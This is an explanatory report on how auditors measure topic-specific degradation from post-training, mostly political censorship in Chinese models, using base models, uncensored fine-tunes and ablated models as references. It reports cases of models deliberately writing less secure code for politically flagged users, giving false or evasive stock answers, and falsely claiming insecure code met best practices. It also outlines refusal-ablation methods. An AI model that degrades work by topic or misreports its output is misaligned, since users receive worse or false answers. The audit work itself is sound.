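# Base models and uncensored fine-tunes as baselines for degradation introduced in post-training

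## What is compared, and why a reference model is needed

A language model may answer worse on one subject than on others of the same difficulty. This can happen because its training texts contained little about the subject, or because a later stage of training taught it to refuse, evade or give wrong answers. The second case is topic-specific degradation, in which the later training worsens answers on one subject more than it worsens answers in general. To detect it, an auditor needs to know how the model would have answered without that training. Nobody outside the developer can query such a model, so auditors use a substitute, called the reference model, and compare its scores with the audited model's.

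Most of the published work concerns Chinese models and Chinese politics. Chinese rules require generative AI services to adhere to "core socialist values", so auditors have reason to expect degradation and a good idea of where to look for it. The method would work for any subject and any developer's models.

### How a chat model is made

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer adjusts a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next word fragment in a very large body of text. The checkpoint at the end of this stage is the base model. It already has most of the facts and skills of the later product, but it continues text and doesn't reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may write an answer or more questions. The model also picks up gaps and slants in its training text. An East Asia Forum article, summarised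 in The Free Press Journal's *DeepSeek AI Faces Global Trust Concerns Over China's Censorship & Information Controls*, argues that Chinese state control of the media affects all language models in this way, wherever their developers are.

Post-training is all the training after pretraining that shapes behaviour, and it usually has several parts. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to reproduce example replies. The model learns to respond like an assistant, and also picks up any refusals and stock phrases in the examples. In preference training, people or another model compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to give the preferred kind more often. This can suppress answers that the model is able to give. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success, for instance when its code passes a test. The model improves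 at the rewarded tasks but may get worse at others. The result of post-training is the chat model, a term that here includes reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer.

Post-training usually adds far less factual knowledge than pretraining, but it strongly affects how much of what the model knows reaches the user. Reference models are useful because, if post-training has hidden an ability in the chat model without destroying it, a related model such as its base model or an uncensored fine-tune may still show it.

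A company that hosts a model can add filters and hidden instructions that are not part of the weights. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, answered differently from the other models, while the copy hosted on Amazon's cloud service did not. But filters cannot fully explain R1's behaviour. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Naseh and colleagues in which R1's censorship persisted across languages and passed to models distilled from it (trained on its output). An auditor therefore has to record which copy gave the answers, and should run the weights directly where possible.

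R1 also shows how the term "base model" can mislead. DeepSeek made R1 by putting its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, through rounds of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But papers and model cards (the descriptions that accompany released weights) often use "base" for whatever model someone started to modify, so on the card of a decensored R1, the "base model" is the original, censored R1. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries*, seems to use the term in this looser sense when he writes that 70% of newly fine-tuned models start from a Chinese "base model". If a decensored R1's gain "over base" is measured against R1, it is the effect of the modification, but if it is measured against DeepSeek-V3-Base, it also includes the effect of all DeepSeek's post-training.

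### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security vendor CrowdStrike, describes a degradation that a user would hardly notice. CrowdStrike gave R1 50 coding tasks and varied only the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a user's request. The plain version told the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. Other versions added a kind of customer, a political or geographical detail, or both, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". CrowdStrike ran each task five times in each of 121 such settings, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. It used the released weights of the full model, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results.

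A second language model graded the code for security on a scale from 1 to 5. A human annotator graded 85 of the answers as a check, and the automatic judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

With no words added to the prompt, 19% of R1's programs were vulnerable. When the prompt described the work as being for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% were vulnerable. The increase is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the starting rate (8.2 / 19 = 0.43), which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%".

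Fifty tasks sent five times give 250 answers per setting, so 27.2% corresponds to 68 vulnerable programs, against 47 or 48 at the baseline. If the answers are treated as independent, the 8.2-point difference is just over twice its standard error, which is a little under 4 points. Among 120 comparisons with the baseline, chance would produce a few differences of this size. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for several triggers, including Falun Gong (a religious movement banned in China) and the Uyghurs, but gives a vulnerability rate only for the Tibetan control system. For this reason, Uren (2025) suspected in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* that the company had picked an especially bad result.

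In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, the researcher who posts as gersonkroiz tried to reproduce the effect and failed. The first experiment tested two of the triggers and a control on 20 tasks, with five answers each. Later ones used a simpler yes-or-no judge, ordinary programming problems, and 282 samples from a public security test graded by a code scanner. None showed a noticeable difference. gersonkroiz acknowledges that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its design and that the team had no security background. In one experiment the judge marked 85% of the control programs as vulnerable, which leaves little room for a trigger to make things worse. The failure lowers confidence in CrowdStrike's number but does not show that the effect is absent.

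R1's refusals are better evidence that a model can retain an ability its answers don't show. R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong. In these cases, its written reasoning often contained a detailed plan for the task, sometimes with pieces of code, but its final answer was a one-line apology. CrowdStrike called this an "intrinsic kill switch" because it appeared in the raw weights.

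### Five forms of degradation

A loss can take five forms: refusal, evasion by a stock answer, omission, false statement and flawed code. An auditor can recognise a refusal without comparing it to anything, but needs some standard to recognise the other four.

Even refusals can be hard to count. *What's in America's Code?*, a 2026 study by the American consultancy Booz Allen, tested five models using a prompt design much like CrowdStrike's. On mock US government tasks that touched on China, its chart shows mean refusal rates of 8% for DeepSeek V4-Pro and 80% for MiniMax M2.5, both Chinese models, and 2% for the American model Claude Opus 4.6. But according to the study's text, every Chinese model refused the China version of these tasks in all cases, which contradicts the 8% figure. Refusals also distort other measurements. Because of them, Booz Allen could score only 1,016 of its 3,389 runs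 for vulnerabilities, and the tasks a model agrees to do may not resemble the ones it refuses.

A stock answer gives a formula in place of a reply to the question. Reporters for CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* asked Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, a factual question about Winnie the Pooh, whom dissidents have compared to Xi Jinping. Qwen told them to "use respectful language" and suggested other questions about China's development. That reply is odd enough to arouse suspicion, but a blander one would pass for ordinary caution unless it were compared with the model's replies to similar questions or another model's reply to the same one. *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025) found many such templates in R1's answers about China and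 attributes R1's bias score of about 0.36, the highest of the six models it compares, to them.

An answer that omits a fact can be true but incomplete. According to CBS News, Qwen does not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. A reader who has never heard of the suppression won't notice that it is missing.

A false statement is easier to notice for someone who knows the subject, but someone who doesn't will still miss it. Qwen's answer to CBS News was that there are no forced labour camps for Uyghurs in China, only vocational training centres. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports contrasting answers from two models: a DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while a model distilled from it answered that evidence shows the state held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

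CrowdStrike measured degradation in the form of poorer work on a task, and the subject that triggers it can be unrelated to the task. In one example, R1 was asked to write payment code in PHP for a financial institution in Tibet. The code contained hard-coded secrets and was not valid PHP, yet R1 told the user that it followed "PayPal's best practices".

An auditor can check for omissions and false statements using an answer key, a list of correct facts for each question taken from documents, and can check code using scanners and test attacks. These methods can establish that an answer is bad, but not that the model was ever capable of a better one. A small model that gets a date in Tibetan history wrong may have had no training against the subject, and R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time even when the prompts contained no political words.

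### The missing model and its three substitutes

CrowdStrike avoided this problem by comparing R1 with itself under different prompts. Such a comparison can show a difference but, as CrowdStrike concedes, cannot establish its origin. The company thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code, and suggests that political training may have attached negative associations to certain names, which then affect unrelated work. But the associations could equally have come from the pretraining text, or the added phrase may matter simply because it changes the wording. In Booz Allen's test, a prompt that named a US government agency raised the vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder by 130% and left that of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 unchanged. But it also moved the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 18% in the safer direction, although nobody suspects Claude of having been trained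 for or against the US government.

A narrower limit is that the design works only when the subject is incidental to the task. A researcher can remove Tibet from a request for payment code, but removing Tiananmen from a question about the massacre there changes the question.

A second model helps with both problems. Luria, who heads the security start-up Hirundo, describes an experiment in which Qwen3-Coder built the same web service for different customers, 190 times for each of the main ones. Attacks succeeded against 70% of the apps for an American defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026). Hirundo then repeated the test on a copy whose weights it had edited to remove the model's political alignment, and the difference disappeared. This ties the effect to something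 the edit changed, which comparing prompts could not have done. Luria, whose company sells the edit, writes that the result "proves" the weakness is in the weights. But pretraining also affects the weights, so the result does not identify the stage of training responsible.

Models from other companies can also serve as baselines, as in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment*. Its baselines were mostly Western, and the paper warns that Eastern ones could have changed the result. Models from different companies vary in size, pretraining text and much else besides politics, so the gap between their scores reflects all of these differences.

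The ideal reference would be the same chat model, with the same pretraining and the same post-training except for the part that caused the loss. To build it one would have to know which examples or rewards did the damage, and then repeat the rest of the training without them. Auditors fall back on an available relative, at a price that a short identity makes plain:

reference score − chat score = (ideal score − chat score) + (reference score − ideal score)

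The left side is the raw gap, which the auditor can measure. The first bracket on the right is the loss the auditor wants to know. The second is the reference distortion, the error that comes from using a substitute. Suppose the chat model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, the ideal model would answer 70, and the reference answers 62. The raw gap is 12 points, but the true loss is 20, because the reference scores 8 points below the ideal model. The auditor can then subtract the raw gap on a control topic, a subject of matched difficulty where nobody suspects a loss. This gives the adjusted gap, which removes the distortion the two topics share.

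The first candidate for a reference model is the pretrained base model, which for R1 is DeepSeek-V3-Base. It has the same pretraining as R1 but none of the post-training suspected of causing the degradation. It also lacks the post-training that improved R1's reasoning and trained it to answer users' questions, so it may score badly on a question even if it learned the answer in pretraining.

An uncensored fine-tune is a chat model trained further on examples that answer questions it used to refuse or evade. The best-known is R1-1776, which the search company Perplexity made from R1. Such a model still behaves like a chat model, which makes the comparison much more direct. But the added examples can teach it facts and phrasings that the original model never had. Its score may then exceed the ideal model's and make the loss look larger than it is.

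The last of the three is an ablated model, a chat model modified by refusal-direction ablation (also called abliteration). This method removes from the model's weights or activations the direction that separates prompts it refuses from prompts it answers. It gives the model no new answers to copy, so it avoids the main danger of R1-1776. But it targets refusal, the one form of degradation an auditor could already see, and a model that no longer refuses may still omit the same facts and repeat the same false statements.

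## Measuring a loss that is specific to one topic

An adjusted gap needs four scores, because the chat model and the reference model each answer questions on the suspect topic and on a control topic. The calculation takes only three subtractions, but an error in only one of the four scores changes the result by its full amount. Most of the design is meant to prevent such errors.

### Setting up the comparison

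The auditor writes questions on the suspect topic and on one or more control topics. Both models then answer the same questions under the same conditions, including language and numerical precision. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that answers from the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking matched about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) reports that a 70-billion-parameter version of R1-1776 refused ten groups of topics with its weights rounded to 8 bits, and none of the ten at 16 bits. An auditor who compares a compressed model with an uncompressed one may therefore find a gap caused by the compression.

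The next step is to prepare an answer key. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) uses a grading scheme that suits an audit well. The grader, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, first decides whether an answer is a refusal. If it isn't, Gemini marks each fact in the key as mentioned, not mentioned or contradicted. This separates omissions from false statements, which a single mark out of ten would combine. However, the scheme favors longer answers. One of the paper's techniques, having the model continue a plain text, revealed the most facts partly because it produced the longest answers. An auditor can limit this effect by capping the length or asking for a fixed number of facts.

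Casademunt and colleagues wanted to compare ways of getting honest answers out of censored models, and two of their choices would bias an audit. First, they built the answer key by having GPT-4.1-mini answer each question 20 times and keeping the facts that appeared at least three times and passed a check by a second model. The key therefore lacks any fact that GPT-4.1-mini leaves out, which gives an advantage to a reference model that resembles it. Second, they selected the 100 questions, from 960 candidates, on which Qwen3-32B, one of the models under test, had scored worst. Some of those low scores were bad luck, and others reflect weak spots of the kind every model has. A second model of equal ability but with different weak spots would probably do better on these questions, and an auditor would mistake the difference for a loss. The auditor can avoid this by choosing questions without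 looking at the chat model's answers.

Each model answers every question several times, since it may answer truthfully on one attempt and falsely on the next. Casademunt and colleagues took ten answers per question. The auditor then removes the models' names, shuffles the answers and passes them to the grader. Names and reputations can sway a model used as a grader. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), prestige cues shifted language models' annotations by 12 to 13 points.

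### The formula for the adjusted gap

The raw gap G is the sum of the loss L and the reference distortion b, which is positive when the reference scores above the undegraded chat model. With S for a model's mean score, t for the suspect topic and c for the control topic,

G(t) = S(ref,t) − S(chat,t) = L(t) + b(t)

The same holds for the control topic, so the adjusted gap is

G(t) − G(c) = L(t) − L(c) + b(t) − b(c)

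If the control topic is not degraded, L(c) is zero and the adjusted gap equals L(t) + b(t) − b(c), which is the true loss plus the difference between the two distortions.

A reference that scores 8 points too low on every subject has b(t) = b(c) = −8, and its distortion cancels, but a distortion confined to the suspect topic does not. If an uncensored fine-tune learned new facts about Tibet from its added examples and now scores 10 points above the undegraded chat model on Tibet, and nowhere else, the adjusted gap is 10 points too large. An auditor cannot detect this from the four scores, because a real loss of 10 points would produce the same numbers. The auditor needs other evidence about the reference, such as results from a test with a planted degradation.

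If post-training lowered the chat model's scores by the same amount on both topics, L(t) and L(c) also cancel. An auditor wants this, since a general loss is not topic-specific. But if the developer suppressed the control topic as well, the subtraction removes part of the effect the audit was meant to find.

### An invented example with two reference models

The scores below are invented. Each comes from 400 questions, answered once.

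| | Suspect topic | Control topic |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 52% | 74% |
| Base model | 60% | 66% |
| Raw gap with the base model | +8 | −8 |
| Uncensored fine-tune | 45% | 73% |
| Raw gap with the fine-tune | −7 | −1 |

With the base model as the reference, the adjusted gap is 8 − (−8) = 16 points. The base model scores 8 points lower than the chat model on the control topic, as expected of a model that hasn't been trained to answer questions. If this lack of training lowers its score on the suspect topic by the same amount, the raw gap of 8 points is only half of the loss.

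The standard error of a score p from 400 questions is the square root of p(1 − p)/400, which is between 2.2 and 2.5 points here. If the four cells are independent, the standard error of the adjusted gap is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, or about 4.8 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 7 to 25 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

With the uncensored fine-tune as the reference, the adjusted gap is −7 − (−1) = −6 points, and the loss disappears. The chat model's scores are the same in both calculations, so the 22-point difference comes entirely from the references. That difference is more than four times its standard error, so at least one of the references must have a distortion specific to the topic.

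At least two explanations fit these numbers. If the true loss is 16 points, the undegraded chat model would have scored 68% on the suspect topic. The base model's scores are then 8 points too low on both topics, while the fine-tune's are 23 points too low on the suspect topic and 1 point too low on the other. The fine-tune could fall this far short on the suspect topic if it still repeats the chat model's false statements. If instead the fine-tune's scores are off by the same amount on both topics, there was no loss, and the base model's score on the suspect topic is much too high. An auditor who had run only one of the comparisons would not have seen that the two conflict.

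Published results can be just as sensitive to the choice of reference. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) computed an adjusted gap for refusals, using four American models as the reference for four Chinese ones. They used 58 requests for help with authoritarian abuses, such as rigging an election, and 58 other harmful requests of similar severity. The difference in refusal rates between the Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for the first set. This adjusted gap fell to 16.8 points without GPT-4o, and to −0.9 without both GPT-4o and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

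Liu and colleagues also tested whether the difference between the Chinese and American models could have arisen by chance. They divided the eight models into two groups of four in all 70 possible ways, and about a quarter of the divisions produced a difference at least as large as the real one (p = 0.243). More questions would not have reduced the uncertainty much, because it came from having only eight models. An audit of one chat model avoids this problem as long as its conclusion is about that model and not about Chinese models in general.

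### Scoring refusals separately

Suppose a chat model answers 50 of 100 questions, refuses the rest, and gets 40 right, while the reference answers all 100 and gets 65 right. If refusals count as failures, the chat model scores 40% and trails the reference by 25 points. If only answered questions count, it scores 80% and leads by 15 points.

Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The 40% is the share of all questions on which a user gets a correct answer. The 80% is the share of the chat model's answers that are correct, on a set of questions that may be easier than the rest. Neither figure measures how many questions the chat model could get right if it answered them all. It would get at least 40 right, if it failed every question it had refused, and at most 90, if it got all of those right. The raw gap between the two models' abilities is therefore somewhere between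 +25 and −25 points, so we don't know which model could answer more questions correctly.

An auditor can narrow these bounds by assuming that the refused questions are no easier for the chat model than the ones it answered. The model would then get at most 80% of the refused questions right, and the range would become +25 to −15. But this assumption is doubtful for political censorship, where developers may train a model to refuse questions about the events that its pretraining texts covered most fully.

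Suppose a chat model answers 50 of 100 questions on a topic, gets 40 right, and refuses the other 50. If the reference model gets 40 right among the questions the chat model answered and 25 among those it refused, the two models are equally accurate on the questions both answered, and the 25-point gap comes entirely from refusals. If the reference model gets 48 and 17, the chat model's answers are also worse. For each topic, an audit should therefore report the refusal rate, the score with refusals counted as failures, and the score on questions both models answered. A base model rarely refuses but may fail to give any answer, so "no answer" needs its own category.

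Liu and colleagues coded refusals separately from whether the model fulfilled the request, since a reply can deflect or help only in part. Two AI reviewers coded every response. On a sample of 480 responses, their consensus agreed with human coders with a kappa of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In Chinese, the models shifted from open refusal towards deflection, so counting only explicit refusals would have made them look more willing to answer. The researchers also counted blocks by a provider's content filter as refusals. This is reasonable for a study of what users receive, but an audit of the weights should record those blocks separately.

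### Choosing control topics

A good control question is difficult for the same reasons as the suspect question. For a question about the death toll at Tiananmen Square in 1989, the control could be about the 1980 uprising in Gwangju, South Korea, which soldiers also put down and whose death toll is also disputed. A question about the boiling point of ethanol would be a poor match even if models got it right equally often, because a base model's handicap on short facts may differ from its handicap on contested history. The two distortions in the formula cancel only if they are similar in size, so the control should resemble the suspect topic in whatever affects the reference.

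Requests for help can be matched more closely than factual questions, because changing the place in a factual question also changes the answer. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues wrote 72 requests about lawful political activity, each in a China, a foreign and a fictional version. The versions differed only in the cities and the word for the government. For example, Beijing and Shanghai became Washington and Atlanta in the foreign version, and the invented Kingsport and Fairhaven in the fictional one. Chinese models refused the China version substantially more often than the other two, which gave equivalent results.

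To match difficulty, the auditor must measure it independently of the two models being compared. One option is item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. CAISI uses a method inspired by it to place models on a common scale of capability. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) estimates question difficulty with a related kind of statistical model. The auditor would first test the questions on a group of other models that do not share the suspected censorship, since otherwise the suspect questions will look harder than they are.

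A topic that seems harmless can also be affected. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how closely DeepSeek's final answers matched its written reasoning, and compared several sensitive groups of topics with a non-sensitive baseline. The match was significantly poorer for environmental and rural issues, even though the study found no overt censorship on those topics. An auditor who used rural policy as the control for a more obviously political topic might have subtracted a real effect.

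Using several control topics gives some protection against mistaking ordinary variation between topics for a topic-specific loss. The auditor can calculate the adjusted gap against each control, and can also treat each control in turn as if it were the suspect topic. If the controls produce adjusted gaps of up to 10 points among themselves, a 12-point gap on the suspect topic is weak evidence of such a loss.

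Scores near 100% also cause a problem, called a ceiling effect. Suppose the chat model scores 96% on the control topic and the reference 98%, while on the suspect topic they score 60% and 70%. The adjusted gap is 10 − 2 = 8 points, which looks like a topic-specific loss. But the reference could lead by at most 4 points on the control topic, and its lead there is the larger one when measured in odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. The reference's odds are about double the chat model's on the control topic (49 against 24), but only 56% higher on the suspect topic (2.33 against 1.5). When the sign of a result depends on the scale, the data do not support a conclusion. Liu and colleagues checked their experiments with varied wording on a scale of odds as well as in percentage points. An even better approach is to choose control questions on which the models score in the middle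 of the range, near their scores on the suspect topic. The same problem arises at the bottom of the scale, where a model that guesses on a four-option test still gets 25%.

### Errors and biases of model graders

Audits produce thousands of free-text answers, and a language model usually grades them. Such a grader rejects some correct answers and accepts some wrong ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe the effect with two quantities: sensitivity, the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and specificity, the share of wrong answers that it rejects. On average,

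raw score = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true score + (1 − specificity)

With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, the grader overrates any model whose true score is below 75% and underrates any model above it. If these rates are the same in all four cells, the last term cancels and the adjusted gap shrinks by the factor in the first bracket, here 0.6. The 16-point gap in the invented example would be measured as 9.6 points. An auditor can correct the scores by estimating the two rates from answers that people have also graded, then reversing the formula. In one case that Lee and colleagues work out, about 200 such answers narrow the confidence interval for a single score to less than 10 points.

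But graders' error rates may differ by model and topic. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Google's Gemma 3 12B with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B on two subjects from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark with known answers. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points better by the known answers, but one grader put it 12.7 points behind and another 11.5, both with confidence intervals that excluded zero. In mathematics, Gemma was 0.3 points better, but the graders put it 4.6 and 3.8 points behind.

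Fiedler did not calculate an adjusted gap, but it can be calculated from the published figures. With biology as the suspect topic and mathematics as the control, Gemma's true advantage over Qwen is 4.5 points, but it is about −8 points when calculated from the graders' scores. Subtracting the control topic removes only a small part of the error, because both graders were far worse at telling right from wrong in Gemma's biology answers than in Qwen's. Correcting the scores with the same error rates for both models made the result worse, at −33 and −22 points. The best method in the comparison used human-graded answers from each model and got the direction right, but still overstated the difference. An auditor should therefore have people grade a sample from each of the four combinations of model and topic, and report the grader's sensitivity and specificity for each.

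Graders may also favour answers from their own family (models by the same developer). In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked eight medical answers without knowing who had written them. Judges ranked answers from their own family 1.27 positions higher than other judges did. Hiding the models' names is therefore not enough to prevent this bias, perhaps because a grader finds a familiar style more convincing. *Play Favorites* (2025), which controls for the quality of the answers, found family bias in GPT and Claude judges but none in Llama and Mistral judges. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) subtracted human ratings of the same answers and found no significant family preference in any of three families. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out in its review of this work that a simple comparison can confuse favouritism with real differences in quality. The size of the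 effect seems to depend on the judge and on how well the study separates favouritism from quality.

This bias should matter less in the audits described here than in comparisons between companies. A base model, an uncensored fine-tune and an ablated model all belong to the same family as the chat model, so a grader biased for or against that family will tend to score both models in a comparison too high or too low. A censored grader is a greater danger. It may accept the official account of an event and mark down the accurate one, and it will do so only on the suspect topic, where the error will not cancel out. An answer key drawn from documents reduces the risk, because the grader can compare the answer with stated facts and rely less on its training.

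Some studies of political bias have checked for this by adding a second grader from another country. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) had an American and a Chinese model score 1,505 free-text answers about US-China tensions, and they gave identical scores in 97.9% of cases. Because two graders can make the same mistake, the study also had a person label 150 answers, chosen to include many on which graders disagreed. The main grader matched the human label on 82.7% of these and assigned the opposite stance on 4.7%. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which concerns international conflicts, used Claude Opus 4.5 as its grader and tested no other Anthropic model. Its main conclusions held with a second grader from a Chinese developer, and hiding the countries' names changed the scores only slightly. These results suggest that careful grading of political answers is possible, but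 both studies graded stance or bias, which may be easier to recognise than a missing fact.

Adding questions does not make up for a poor choice of grader. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, examined a safety benchmark with three graders and attributed 43.8% of the variance in the overall score to differences between them. Another 16.7% came from their disagreements about particular answers, and less than 0.5% from the wording of the prompt. In the paper's safety and ideology applications, standard errors that ignored such choices were 53 to 70% too small. An adjusted gap is less affected by the choice of grader, because a uniformly strict grader lowers all four scores equally. Disagreements about particular answers do not cancel, but averaging over several graders reduces their effect.

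### Pairing, clustering and the number of questions

The standard error of 4.8 points in the invented example treated the four cells as independent, but both models answered the same questions, and a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends calculating the difference between the two models on each question and taking the standard error of those differences. This removes the variation in difficulty that the models share. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared many pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb, the standard error of a paired difference is about as large as that of one model's score. By this rule, the error in the example falls from 4.8 to about 3.3 points. The reduction may be smaller on the suspect topic, because a degraded model will miss some questions that are easy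 for its reference.

Sampling several answers to each question reduces the error further. On a coding test of 164 questions, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. The auditor should average the answers to each question before calculating the standard error, because treating ten answers to each of 90 questions as 900 independent results would make the error look too small.

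Temperature controls how much a model's answers vary, and setting it to zero is not a good substitute for asking each question several times. Miller shows that a zero temperature can change the expected score and increase the variation between questions. It could also hide what an auditor is looking for, because a model that gives the true answer in three attempts out of ten may give the false one every time at temperature zero.

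Questions are also often related. An auditor may ask ten questions about the same protest, or one question in five wordings, and a model trained to lie about the protest will probably get all of them wrong. Miller treats such groups as clusters and allows for the correlation within them. This tripled the standard error on one reading test, where many questions referred to the same passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles such groups by resampling each question together with all its paraphrases. CrowdStrike's 250 answers per setting came from 50 tasks, so the rough calculation that treated them as independent could be wrong in either direction. Accounting for clustering would raise the standard error, and pairing by task would lower it.

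Under plausible assumptions, Miller's formula for sample size gives about 969 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two models. An adjusted gap is the difference between two such differences, so its variance is twice as large, and detecting a 3-point gap takes about 1,940 questions on the suspect topic and the same number on the control. Few politically sensitive subjects have enough separate facts for that many questions. With 400 questions per topic, an audit has an 80% chance of detecting a loss of about 13 points if the error is 4.8 points (unpaired), or about 9 points if it is 3.3 (paired), so finding nothing would not rule out a smaller loss.

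The required number also depends on what the auditor wants to claim. In its work on evaluation statistics, NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider range of questions the set represents. If the claim concerns only the 400 questions in the test, the auditor can make the error very small by collecting more answers to each. A claim about how a model treats Tibet in general also has to allow for questions that were not in the test.

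An easy way to check all of these calculations is to run the chat model twice and treat the second run as the reference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a null test of this kind. Because both runs use the same model, the true adjusted gap is zero. If much more than 5% of such trials show a significant loss, the procedure's standard errors are too small or its grading is unstable.

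## Using the pretrained base model as the reference

If the base model answers questions about the suspect topic better than the chat model does, post-training is the likely cause. To conclude this, an auditor needs the checkpoint the chat model was trained from and a fair way to compare the two models' answers.

### Choosing the checkpoint

The reference should be the checkpoint from which the developer started post-training. A base model with the same brand name may not be that checkpoint. DeepSeek, for example, built its R1-Distill models from Qwen2.5 and Llama models, so comparing them with DeepSeek-V3-Base would mix the effect of post-training with that of different pretraining.

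Some models have more than one base in their ancestry. Alibaba made the Qwen2.5-Coder base by further pretraining its general Qwen2.5 base on code, then turned the Coder base into a chat model. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) found in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* that such specialised pretraining already causes a model to lose some of its earlier knowledge. An auditor of the Coder chat model should use the Coder base as the reference, because a comparison with the general base would count those losses as effects of post-training.

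If the documentation is missing or doubtful, the auditor can test the model's ancestry. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that needs only the models' outputs. The tester sends the same prompts to the suspected parent, the suspected child and several unrelated models, then checks whether the parent's outputs match the child's significantly more often than those of the closest-matching unrelated model do. A model distilled from another might pass this test without sharing any of its weights. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, avoid this problem by comparing the weights directly. On small test networks, their score perfectly separated fine-tuned, pruned and compressed descendants from independent and distilled models. It also correctly classified ten public LLaMA-2 checkpoints, three related and seven unrelated.

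Such a score shows that two checkpoints are related but not which came first. *Witness Overlap* (2026) determines the order by using a third checkpoint from the same family. Two models fine-tuned separately from one parent have usually moved away from it in nearly unrelated directions. From either child, the directions to the parent and the sibling are similar because moving to either one undoes the child's own training. The likely parent is therefore the checkpoint from which the other two lie in nearly unrelated directions.

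If the developer never published the base, comparing the model with an older or smaller base from the same family can mislead. The two bases had different pretraining, so a gap could reflect a fact that only one of the training texts contained. An early post-training checkpoint is better if one exists, although the comparison can show only what later training did. Otherwise the auditor has to use an uncensored fine-tune or an ablated model. By contrast, for its OLMo 2 models, the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, released the base, a checkpoint after each stage of post-training, and thousands of intermediate checkpoints (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025, *2 OLMo 2 Furious*).

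### Instructions and refusals in base models

Older base models learned mostly from text that people had written for other people. Many recent ones also go through mid-training, a late part of pretraining in which the developer uses a smaller, selected set of texts to improve particular skills. According to the survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), these texts increasingly include instructions with answers, the usual material of supervised fine-tuning. Developers still call the result a base model because it is still trained to predict the next word fragment, or token.

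*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on OLMo 2's successor, is unusually exact about its mid-training data. Of the 100 billion tokens, about 6 billion came from two collections of instructions with answers, and about 8 billion from synthetic examples of written-out reasoning. In a trial run, this material raised the base model's average score from 48.8 to 50.7 and its mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean and English model that used far more synthetic data, which made up about 80% of its 1,150 billion mid-training tokens.

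Such a base is better at answering questions, which helps an auditor because its general handicap against the chat model is smaller. But text generated by a chat model can carry that model's refusals and evasions into the base. Some of this text may have entered the training data by accident. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) warns that training on other models' outputs cannot be ruled out for bases such as Llama and Mistral, and treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a relatively clean example.

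Base models can refuse harmful requests, although in 2024 it was still common to assume that models learned to refuse only in post-training. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to the base models of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. They counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, compared with 90% for the corresponding chat models. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests.

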